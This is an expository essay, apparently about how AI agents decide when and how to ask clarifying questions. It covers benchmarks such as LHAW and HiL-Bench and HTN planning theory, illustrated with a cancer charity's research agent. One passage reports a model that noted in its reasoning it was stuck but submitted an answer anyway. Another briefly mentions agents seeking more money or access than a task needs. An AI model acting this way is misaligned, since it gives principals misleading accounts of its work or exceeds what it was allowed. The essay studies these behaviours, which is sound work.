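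The trustees may also change their minds later. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a robot helping people who were still discovering their own preferences. When the robot assumed that they already knew what they wanted, its help could leave them worse off than no help. The agent should therefore treat the charity's first answer as provisional and return to it when there are results.

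### Questions for a bundle

The most useful questions about a bundle are about choices that only the principal can make. Five subjects cover most of them:

| Subject | A question for the charity | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does a new use of an old drug count as a new treatment? | Whether to screen approved drugs |
| Priorities | Would you rather help 100 people who have no treatment or 1,000 who have a poor one? | The split between rare and common cancers |
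| Trade-offs | Would you wait two more years for a drug with milder side effects? | Which candidates go to trial |
| What must not happen | Is there any research you refuse to fund, such as animal experiments? | Which laboratories the agent can hire |
| When to stop | If the first three candidates fail, should we try a fourth or return the money? | How much to hold in reserve |

Language models can generate questions like these. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), one model given a delivery problem generated a question about whether the person wanted the robot to move all the packages or only some.

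A question can sound important but not help if the answer doesn't change the best plan. In one of Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, learning that the first of two vehicles must return by 10:00 changes the best plan, but learning of a similar deadline for the second does not. In another, the true price of glucose syrup lowers a sweet factory's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't have helped.

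The value of a question can also depend on earlier answers. Counting patients abroad may make little difference to a charity that focuses on common cancers, but it could determine whether a trial for a rare cancer can find enough patients. The agent should therefore ask about priorities first, then recalculate the value of the remaining questions. The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues looks only one question ahead, which they acknowledge is short-sighted, so it could miss two questions that are useful only together.

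The agent should answer factual and technical questions itself. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has an agent report separately how sure it is that its next action will help and how completely the user has described the goal. The agent asks the user a question only when it doubts that the goal is fully described. If the charity's agent doesn't know whether a drug works in bile duct cancer, it should read the trials or consult a specialist, since the charity's staff are unlikely to know.

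How the agent asks also matters. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that learn people's preferences by asking them to compare options. They aimed the comparisons at whatever the person's earlier teaching had covered poorly, and told the person what to pay attention to. In their user study, each change helped the robot learn, and making both helped more. The charity's agent could say, "These two plans cost the same. The first would reach more patients, but the second would help people who have no other option. Which do you prefer?"

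### Alternatives to asking

Instead of asking, the agent could state its assumption, "We assume you want to help as many patients as possible", at the top of its first report and start on plan A. Suppose the charity would notice a wrong assumption 60% of the time, early enough to switch plans without losing anything. Stating the assumption is then worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 7 = 1.26 points, compared with 2.1 for a direct question, so it is the better choice only if it saves more than 0.84 points of interruption and delay.

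Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, their agent asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, and its answers were about as good. Real people may give less helpful corrections. Tang and colleagues gave 19 people a list of facts that a planning agent lacked and had them play its client. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of a standard simulated client's replies. A busy charity may not reply at all, so the agent shouldn't treat silence as approval of a large expense.

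The agent can also start with steps that every reading of the goal requires. Whatever the charity wants, the agent will need to know what trials cost and which approved drugs have good safety records. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) models a similar situation as a "delayed specification" game, in which the agent acts first and learns the goal later. Such an agent has a reason to keep its options open, though the charity wouldn't want it to do so by acquiring more money or access than the work needs. If the agent sends its question and does this work while it waits for an answer, it loses very little time.

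When the common steps run out, the agent can do reversible work first. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that the value of an answer at time t is at most its initial value multiplied by 1 − C(t), where C(t) is the share of actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 40% of the agent's work depends on the "most patients" reading, an answer that was worth 2.1 at the start is now worth at most 1.26. Their experiments confirmed that answers about the goal lose value quickly. The model assumes that none of this work can be undone. In practice, the agent can discard a literature review, but it can't recover money from a signed laboratory contract, so it should settle which reading is intended before signing.

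Showing the charity a draft split is often better than asking an open question, because people may recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who wants an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which. The writer sees one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, and realises that the essay should be personal but restrained. Kim and colleagues trained models to offer options while a user's wishes were unclear and to refine the work as those wishes became clearer. In a study of 75 people doing writing tasks, these models made conversations more satisfying and shortened the work. Choosing whose cancer to treat is harder than choosing a tone, but the trustees may also struggle to describe what they want.

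Reading a draft takes effort too, and *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) includes that effort when choosing what to show. The charity's agent could fit its drafts on one page. One draft might put 80% of the budget into common cancers, another 80% into rare ones, and a third nearly all of it into getting one old drug approved. For each, the agent should say who would benefit and what the charity would give up. The page would also let the trustees object to a part that serves none of their aims before anyone writes a full *satisfaction argument*, an explicit case that the subgoals would together achieve the goal.

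Drafts can also influence the choice they are meant to reveal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with an AI system, so a system that satisfies those preferences may have helped create them. If the agent shows only its preferred split, the trustees may approve it because they have seen no others. The agent should show substantively different splits, describe each in equal detail, and let the trustees reject all of them.

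## How well current agents ask

Anthropic's Claude Code has a tool for asking its users questions, and Codex and Cursor can ask them in interactive modes. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents rarely use these features at the right time and instead fill gaps with confident assumptions. Researchers test this by taking a task that agents can complete, hiding some of the information and watching what the agents do.

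### Hiding part of a task

Pu and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, released their method, LHAW, in February 2026. It hides four kinds of information:

| Kind | Example from LHAW | Equivalent for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary", without saying of what or for whom | Whether success means more patients helped or one drug approved |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight", with no budget | Whether the agent may pay for animal experiments |
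| Input | "Use the latest dataset", without saying where it is | Which hospitals' records the agent may use |
| Context | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team | What the trustees mean by "new" |

A language model first marks the removable pieces of an instruction. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (how badly the task would go without it) and on guessability (how easily an agent could work it out). The best pieces to hide are those with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability). The model can then delete a piece or replace it with a vague or generic phrase.

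These scores are only predictions. In one task, the agent had to calculate each employee's total earnings from two files and put them in a spreadsheet. The altered version left out the calculation but kept a column headed "Total Earnings", so a sensible agent might still guess what to do. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each altered task and classified each gap by the results. A gap is *outcome-critical* if every run fails, *divergent* if some runs succeed but they end in different states, and *benign* if all the runs reach the same successful result. Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent ones and 15 had benign ones. Pu and colleagues discarded the other 18 because removing the information had turned them into different tasks that agents could complete as written.

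The final set has 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks. A language model simulates the user. It has the missing information and reveals it if the agent asks. This table shows the average share of tasks on which a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark | Complete task | Information removed | Removed, with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
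| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Letting agents ask questions recovered just over half of the lost success on MCP-Atlas, but only about a fifth on TheAgentCompany and a third on SWE-Bench Pro. Counting the best of three attempts is also generous, because an agent that guesses differently each time may get lucky once, while the charity has one budget and gets one attempt.

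Most of the improvement from asking came on tasks with outcome-critical gaps. On those tasks in MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14% to 70% when it could ask. Agents had little to gain from asking about benign gaps, which they could fill by inference. GPT-5.2 went from 95% to 85% on tasks with benign gaps, but that is a difference of only two tasks and could be chance.

Agents also differed in how many questions they needed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. A short note in the instructions could change how many questions an agent asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. When it asked fewer questions, its partial-progress score improved by about a third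 less. The charity should therefore tell its agent how available the staff are and which mistakes are serious enough to justify interrupting them.

The most common fault was putting several questions into one. A trustee who gets a single message about rare cancers, animal experiments and patients abroad may answer only the easiest part.

### When the answer arrives

An answer is less useful if the agent has already done most of the work. In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues measured this on 84 of the LHAW tasks by sending agents the missing fact partway through, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it themselves. The researchers sent the fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions each agent had needed with complete instructions. The study used four models and more than 6,000 runs, including some in which the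 agent had the fact from the start and some in which it never got it.

The results on MCP-Atlas show the effect most clearly:

| Missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
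| Context | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

An agent that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. After 30%, most of the benefit was gone, and after 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. The benefit of learning about missing inputs declined more slowly, probably because an agent can look for the right file or table while it works. The constraint row is not very informative, since agents nearly always failed those tasks even with complete instructions. The context row is based on only five pairs of a task and a model.

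The sharp drop for goals comes from 18 such pairs, on short tasks of 6 to 20 actions. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it, perhaps because code is fairly easy to change late. On TheAgentCompany, learning the goal made no clear difference at any point, but agents that knew it from the start succeeded only 20% of the time. According to the study's abstract, an answer in the second half of the work leaves agents worse off than no answer. This is true of some results, such as inputs on MCP-Atlas, but not of SWE-Bench Pro as a whole.

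The missing "goal" could also be as small as a file format. In one task, all three models produced JSON when the user wanted CSV, which spreadsheet programs can open. The charity's choice of which cancer patients to help would affect much more of the work, so it has an even stronger reason to settle its goal early.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with the bound from the previous section, VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)), where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, the bound can't be right, because if the agent's first action is to order a review of lung cancer trials, C is already 1 and an answer is worthless, even though almost the whole budget is unspent. The bound makes more sense if C is the share of the whole job that the agent has done and can't undo. In the charity example, a perfect answer was worth 2.1 points at the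 start. It is worth at most 1.89 once the agent has irreversibly spent 10% of the budget on common cancers, and at most 1.05 once it has spent half.

The actual value can fall faster than this limit. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the goal from the start added 40 points to the success rate, but learning it after 30% of the work added only 10. If the charity's answer lost value at the same rate, it would be worth about 2 points after 10% of the work and 0.5 after 30%. If asking lost 1 point, the question would then be worth asking after 10% of the work but not after 30%.

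When agents decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions, told them that critical information might be missing, and ran 100 sessions with each on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

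Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on a larger set of tasks from the same benchmark, and the models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. The results differ as much between the two studies as between the models, so neither study can be used to predict how often an agent would ask the charity's staff.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately from the ability to use the answer. The researchers took 500 reports of software faults and had a language model write a short summary of each, leaving out details such as error messages. Agents received either the full report or the summary and could ask questions. A good agent would ask questions when given a summary and start work without asking when given the full report.

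When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When told that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18%, and it asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked unnecessarily about 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked about anything. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the results show that telling an agent to ask more doesn't necessarily make it better at knowing when to ask.

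In another part of the study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. Every agent repaired more faults than it had from the summaries alone, up to 74% more, but fewer than with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It asked about four questions per task and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with about six.

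An agent writing code may overlook gaps that a separate agent would notice. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested a system in which one agent looks for gaps and another writes the code, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given incomplete descriptions of the same set of software faults, the system resolved 69.4% of them, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The charity could similarly have one agent look for unstated assumptions in the plan while another does the research.

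Some gaps don't appear until the work has begun. Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench around such gaps, which they call "blockers". Experts put three to five blockers in each of 300 programming and database tasks by removing facts, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. One task, for example, was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, with no definition of "quick". An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass.

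An agent could find all the blockers by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measure how well it chooses its questions. *Precision* is the share of its questions that concern a real blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers it asks about. Their measure, Ask-F1, combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it an Ask-F1 of about 15%.

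In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore them. So the charity's agent shouldn't expect to think of every question on the first day. For example, it might learn only from the trial records that a rare cancer has too few patients in the charity's own country.

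### Scores in December 2026

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. These scores come from Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard as it stood on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT 6.1 Terra | 68.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.7 |

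The leaderboard doesn't label this column, but the numbers match fractions of 300 tasks, so they are probably the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. The margins of error are about 4 to 6 points for most of these models, so the top three are too close to rank. Claude Opus 4.6 also scores higher here than its combined result of 24% in April, so comparing models within the leaderboard is safer than comparing them with the original study.

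Newer models haven't always been better at asking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, slightly below Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below GPT 5.5 at 39.7. The best agents still fail about a fifth of the HiL-Bench tasks, though they almost never fail similar programming tasks when the instructions are complete. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page showed a top score of 99.4% in October 2026 on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark that supplied half of HiL-Bench's tasks.

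### Training agents to ask

Developers can somewhat improve how well agents ask without retraining the model. Matsnev's method, which needs only a change to the instructions, separates doubt about the next action from doubt about the request. Matsnev tested it on five models in shopping and household tasks, half of which had missing details. In the household tasks, it raised the average F1 score for knowing when to ask by 73% over a method with a single confidence rating. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, similarly separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions, and applies this distinction to the settings an agent must fill in when it uses a tool.

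Training can go further by rewarding good questions. One method rewards a question for how much uncertainty its answer removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p, where each p is the probability of one possible goal. The *information gain* of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

In the charity example, the agent gives "most patients" a probability of 0.7 and "neglected cancers" 0.3, an entropy of about 0.88 bits, so a question that settles which goal the trustees mean gains 0.88 bits. But if the trustees are equally likely to care more about lung cancer or breast cancer, a question that settles that gains 1 bit. A reward based only on information gain would therefore favour the second question, even if the answer doesn't change the plan.

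*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reduces this problem by aiming for questions that both clarify the user's goal and make the agent's later tool use more reliable. In tests that included simulated customer service for a shop, agents completed more tasks with very few extra exchanges. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models with a related measure, counterfactual information gain.

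Trinh and colleagues instead rewarded a model for finding blockers. Each question earned 0.3 points if it concerned a real blocker and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or a repeat, and the model earned up to 1 more point at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Without that final reward, a question raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a blocker, because 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. After training on 120 tasks, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 asked better questions and solved more tasks when tested on 30 others. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model had probably learned something more general than which facts tend to be missing from a database request.

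These rewards treat every blocker as equally important. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) gives more weight to information that has more effect on success, and also rewards questions that a user could realistically answer. Someone who reports a software fault can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably doesn't know which part of the program's internal logic failed. With questions from the paper's trained 8-billion-parameter model, a coding agent repaired 36.8% of faults, the same share as with GPT-5's questions, and used an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

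### When the principal hasn't decided

All of these benchmarks have a serious weakness as evidence about bundles, because the answer hidden from the agent already exists. Trinh and colleagues accept a blocker only if it has a single, unambiguous resolution. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, bases its scripted users' replies in longer conversations on intentions that people wrote down beforehand. But when the charity's agent asks whether to help 1,000 people a little or 100 people a lot, the trustees may never have discussed it.

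LHAW also filters out instructions that are missing information but still read like complete tasks. Pu and colleagues give the example of removing the age range from a request to list users in that range. The shorter instruction no longer matches what the user wanted, but it is still a valid task, so their method discards it. The charity's instruction, "Find new treatments for cancer", also reads like a complete task, so LHAW would probably discard it too.

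The simulated users make this problem worse. In HiL-Bench, an agent that asks about anything other than a blocker is told "irrelevant question". LHAW's simulated user tells the agent to use its best judgement, and the one in Ambig-SWE says it doesn't have the information. These replies make scoring consistent, but a question that helps someone make a decision would count as a mistake. The agent would also lose 0.1 points for it under the reward that Trinh and colleagues used, so training could teach an agent to avoid the questions that a charity with undecided trustees most needs to hear.

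Real users are also less predictable than a simulated user that has the full specification from the start and reveals the right part on request. In a study by Tang and colleagues, people playing a planning agent's client often left out the fact that would have fixed a bad plan. Wen and colleagues followed junior researchers and found that they usually added to their questions after seeing an answer.

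A better test would use real people making a real choice. Researchers could ask several small charities to set priorities for a grant, with some working alone and others answering an agent's questions first. The charities would later read what the resulting plans had produced and say whether they still agreed with their priorities. An agent would do well if the charities it questioned rarely regretted their decisions and hadn't spent too much time answering. This test would be slow and expensive and have no answer key, but it would measure whether the agent had helped people decide what they wanted.

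## What hierarchical planning teaches about splitting goals

Once the charity has said what it wants, the agent has to turn the answer into steps someone can carry out. Researchers in automated planning have built programs that do this since the 1970s and proved when splitting a goal saves work and when it causes trouble. Their best-known method is *hierarchical task network (HTN) planning*, in which a program keeps replacing large tasks with smaller ones until only actions are left.

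### Replacing tasks with smaller tasks

HTN planning existed for years mainly as working programs, with little theory to explain them. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, gave it a precise definition. A *primitive task* is an action that someone can carry out directly, such as signing a contract. A *compound task* involves several other tasks, and a *method* is a recipe that lists them. A *task network* is a collection of tasks with constraints on them, such as which must come first. The planner works as follows:

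1. Pick a compound task in the network.
2. Pick a method for that task.
3. Replace the task with the method's smaller tasks, and add the method's constraints to the network.
4. Repeat until only primitive tasks remain, then look for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

If the planner gets stuck, it *backtracks*, which means that it returns to an earlier choice and tries another method.

Suppose the charity has decided to focus on rare cancers and has £400,000 to test the old heart drug in 20 patients with the bone tumour. The planner has these methods, with invented costs:

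| Compound task | Method | Cost | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the drug | Pay a contract laboratory to make it | £150,000 | None |
| Get the drug | Buy it from the manufacturer | £60,000 | The manufacturer agrees to sell |
| Enrol 20 patients | Use one specialist hospital | £50,000 | The hospital sees at least 20 such patients a year |
| Enrol 20 patients | Use a network of hospitals | £200,000 | None |

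The planner starts with one compound task, "test the drug in 20 patients". The only method for it has four parts: get the drug, get ethics approval (£10,000), enrol the patients, and treat and scan them (£100,000). Approval has to come before enrolment, and treatment has to come last. The agent can get the drug and get approval in either order, so it can do both at once.

If the planner tries the methods in the order the table lists them, it first chooses the contract laboratory. It then tries the specialist hospital, finds that only six such patients a year go there, and switches to the hospital network. The plan now costs £460,000, which is too much. The planner has no other way to enrol patients, so it backtracks to its choice of supplier. The manufacturer agrees to sell, the cost falls to £370,000, and only primitive tasks remain.

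The planner lost only some computing time by backtracking. If the agent had signed the laboratory's contract before it looked into enrolment, backtracking could have cost £150,000. The agent should therefore work out the expensive parts of a plan in detail before it commits to any of them.

In *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), the same three researchers proved that an algorithm of this kind is sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns solves the problem and that it can find a plan if the methods allow one.

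Older planners, called STRIPS-style after an early program, accept any sequence of actions that makes the goal true, whereas an HTN planner accepts only sequences that its methods can produce. Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to get to New York but has no driving licence. A STRIPS-style planner might produce a plan that includes learning to drive. An HTN method can rule this out by allowing driving only for people who already have a licence. The charity could set limits in the same way. If no method includes animal experiments, no plan will include them, however useful they might be. But the planner will also miss any good route that nobody thought to include in a method.

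Erol and colleagues also distinguish compound tasks from *goal tasks*. Building a house is a compound task, and buying a house doesn't accomplish it. Having a house is a goal task, which the planner can accomplish in any way its methods allow. The difference matters for the charity because an agent can complete the compound task "Research treatments for bone tumours" by carrying out every step, even if patients end up with nothing. The goal task "Patients with bone tumours have an approved treatment" stays unfinished until the statement is true.

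### When an outline can be trusted

A planner can save a lot of work by making an outline first. Suppose a plan needs eight actions and there are ten options for each. A planner that tried every sequence would have to consider 100 million. If it instead finds a two-step outline, expands each step into two, and then expands each of those four steps into two, it solves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 small problems. Each has at most 100 possible sequences, so the planner considers at most 700 in total.

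This calculation follows Bacchus and Yang's model in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*. It assumes that the planner can solve the small problems independently, as with the clicking dials on Simon's safe. If the last four problems all affect one another, the planner has to solve them together, which again means searching for eight actions at once.

The model's other assumption is that the outline works. A hierarchy has what Bacchus and Yang call the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a concrete one without going back to change the abstract plan.

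The charity's trial shows how the property can fail. Suppose the agent ignores money in its first outline and adds costs later. It might accept the outline "contract laboratory, approval, enrolment, treatment" because every step is possible, even though every version costs at least £400,000. An outline with the manufacturer leads to an affordable plan. The agent could avoid this mistake by including the budget in the outline from the start. It should do the same with any other condition that could make the whole plan fail, such as how many patients have the disease.

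Bacchus and Yang warn that the property is "not often met in practice". In experiments with two planners, Abstrips and AbTweak, abstraction made the search more efficient only when most outlines could be refined, and otherwise sometimes slowed it down. Their model therefore includes a probability p that an outline can be refined in the next round of detail. If p is 0.7 and the rounds are independent, an outline has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of being refined through three rounds.

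*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, a related analysis, predicts a "phase boundary" as this probability changes. If hardly any outlines survive, the planner discovers the bad ones early, and if nearly all survive, it rarely has to backtrack. The difficult cases are in between, where a bad outline can last several rounds before it fails. Drug research has the same problem, since a drug that fails in a dish costs far less than one that fails in its final trial.

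Bacchus and Yang also wrote a program, Highpoint, that takes a hierarchy produced by an earlier program and improves it with information from a testing phase. In their experiments, planners did better with the improved hierarchies. The charity's agent could run a similar test by working out one trial in detail for each way of dividing the cancers. If most of the trials are impossible, it should change the division before it plans the rest.

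### Proving that a high-level step can work

An agent can sometimes prove that an outline will work without filling in all the details. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe showed how to do this with *angelic semantics*, which describes a high-level action by the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach. It is called angelic because the planner chooses the refinement itself, so only one has to reach the goal, whereas every refinement would have to work if an opponent chose.

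The exact set of reachable states is often too hard to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic one includes every reachable state and perhaps some that are out of reach. The pessimistic one includes only states that the planner can definitely reach. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the planner can discard the outline and all its refinements. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the planner can commit to the outline and work out each step separately. Otherwise, it adds detail to the outline and checks again.

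Planners can apply the same idea to costs. Suppose the agent has firm prices from the contract laboratory and the hospital network, but hasn't yet contacted the manufacturer or the specialist hospital:

| Task | Lowest possible cost | Cost the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Get the drug | £60,000 | £150,000 |
| Get ethics approval | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Enrol 20 patients | £50,000 | £200,000 |
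| Treat and scan the patients | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| **Total** | **£220,000** | **£460,000** |

With a budget of £200,000, the agent can immediately reject the trial, and with £500,000 it can immediately commit. With £400,000, it needs to know more. If the manufacturer agrees to sell the drug for £60,000, the guaranteed total falls to £370,000, and the agent can commit without contacting the specialist hospital, though it might still contact the hospital to save money.

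Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, identified two conditions that ensure this kind of planning keeps the best plan. First, every concrete plan that belongs to a high-level action must also belong to at least one of its refinements, so that no plan is lost when the planner adds detail. Second, the bounds on cost must be correct. Using abstractions that met both conditions, they found near-optimal plans for robot movement in problems with 10<sup>13</sup> states.

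The first condition is easy to break when dividing a broad goal. If the agent divides cancer by the organ where it started, it may leave out patients whose doctors can't tell where the cancer began. Those patients will get nothing, however well the agent plans for each organ.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) distinguishes two ways an outline can match the details. In a *sound* abstraction, any high-level plan that provably works has a detailed version that works. In a *complete* one, any detailed plan that provably works has a high-level version that works. An agent with a sound but incomplete outline can trust the plans it finds, but it may overlook better ones.

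Angelic reasoning applies only to choices the agent controls, such as who supplies the drug, and not to whether the tumours shrink. The agent could therefore prove that 20 patients will receive the drug within budget, but it would have to estimate the probability that the trial will produce a treatment.

### Subgoals that get in each other's way

A plan can fail even if every subgoal is easy to achieve alone. Planning researchers usually illustrate this with the *Sussman anomaly*, a puzzle named after Gerald Sussman. Block C is on top of block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the planner can move only one block at a time.

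The obvious subgoals are "A on B" and "B on C". If the planner starts with the first, it moves C off A and onto the table and puts A on B. But then it has to take A off B before it can put B on C. If it starts with the second, it puts B on C while C is still on A, and then has to take the pile apart to free A. The best plan takes three moves: put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. The planner can find this plan only if it starts on the first subgoal, finishes the second, and then returns to the first.

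Richard Korf called subgoals *serializable* if a planner can achieve them one at a time, in some order, without undoing one to reach the next. In the easiest case, any order works. The tutorial *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two subgoals *trivially serializable* if the planner can extend every plan for either one into a plan for both. Whether this holds depends partly on the planner. A planner that leaves the order of its steps open can later insert a step in the middle, so it can extend more of its partial plans, but those plans take more work to handle.

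The charity's trial could have the same problem as the blocks. Suppose the agent has two subgoals, to find out whether the heart drug shrinks bone tumours and to find out which mutation predicts a response. The shortest route to the first is to treat 20 patients and scan them, but by then it is too late to collect tissue from the untreated tumours. The agent can't finish the second subgoal first either, because it doesn't yet know who will respond. It has to take tissue samples, treat the patients, and then compare the responses with the mutations. Unlike moving a block, treating a patient can't be undone, so before any irreversible step the agent should check what every other subgoal needs from that step.

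Sometimes each subgoal is easy, and most of the difficulty comes from combining them. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner showed that simple search could provably solve many standard planning problems quickly if each goal was a single fact. For the many original problems that asked for several facts at once, they used the same search to split the goal into a series of subgoals and solve each one.

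### Limits that make planning easier

Erol and colleagues proved that no program can always determine whether an HTN problem has a solution. This question is *semi-decidable*, meaning that a systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but may go on forever if none does.

The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols, much as methods replace tasks with smaller tasks. Computer scientists already knew that no program can always tell whether two such grammars have a sentence in common. Erol and colleagues turned each grammar into a compound task and alternated the two tasks so that the second had to match each symbol the first produced. A plan then existed only if the grammars shared a sentence, so a program that could solve every HTN problem could also solve the grammar problem.

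This happens even when the number of states is finite. A STRIPS-style plan never needs to pass through the same state twice, so the number of states limits how long it has to be, but a compound task may require passing through a state many times, which removes that limit.

Planning becomes easier if people restrict the methods. These results are for problems without variables, in which every task refers to specific things:

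| Restriction | Can a program always tell whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| The planner can expand tasks only to a fixed depth | Yes |
| All tasks have a fixed order | Yes, but the time needed can grow exponentially |
| At most one task in each network is compound, and it comes last | Yes, and the problem is about as hard as STRIPS-style planning |
| All tasks are primitive, in any order | Yes, but no known method is fast in every case |
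| All tasks are primitive, in a fixed order | Yes, quickly |

*Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) lists the fixed-order problem as EXPTIME-complete, so exponential growth in solving time is unavoidable in the worst case. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) studies limits on the number of compound tasks, how deeply they expand and how large the expansions are. If any one of these limits is missing, some problems that are easy with only primitive tasks become hard.

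The charity doesn't need to worry much about undecidability. If every action costs at least £1, a budget of £400,000 rules out endless plans. But an agent can still waste the whole budget on tasks that keep producing more tasks. For example, "follow up a promising lead" could mean reading ten papers, each with two more leads. Limiting follow-ups to three rounds would stop this.

Erol and colleagues concluded that interactions between compound tasks are the hardest part of HTN planning. Planning is easier when tasks have a fixed order, because the planner finishes each one before starting the next and their steps never mix. The charity could likewise run its disease programmes separately and have them exchange results only at set times. This is risky, though, because some tasks, such as those involving the tissue samples, have to overlap.

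Giving the planner more freedom can also make the problem decidable. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that a program can always tell whether a plan exists if the planner may add actions that aren't in any method. The charity might not want this, because the agent could then add an animal experiment that the approved methods left out, and the charity would have to forbid such actions explicitly.

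### Learning each part separately

HTN planners need a description of what every action does. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent instead learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Learning can be very slow when the goal takes hundreds of steps, so researchers have also tried splitting the goal into parts.

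One approach, by Sutton, Precup and Singh, uses *options*. In its simplest form, an option is a ready-made policy for part of the work, with a rule for when to stop. The agent learns when to use each option, treating it as a single action. The charity might give its agent a standard procedure for reviewing a drug's safety and let it decide which drugs to review. The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole procedure.

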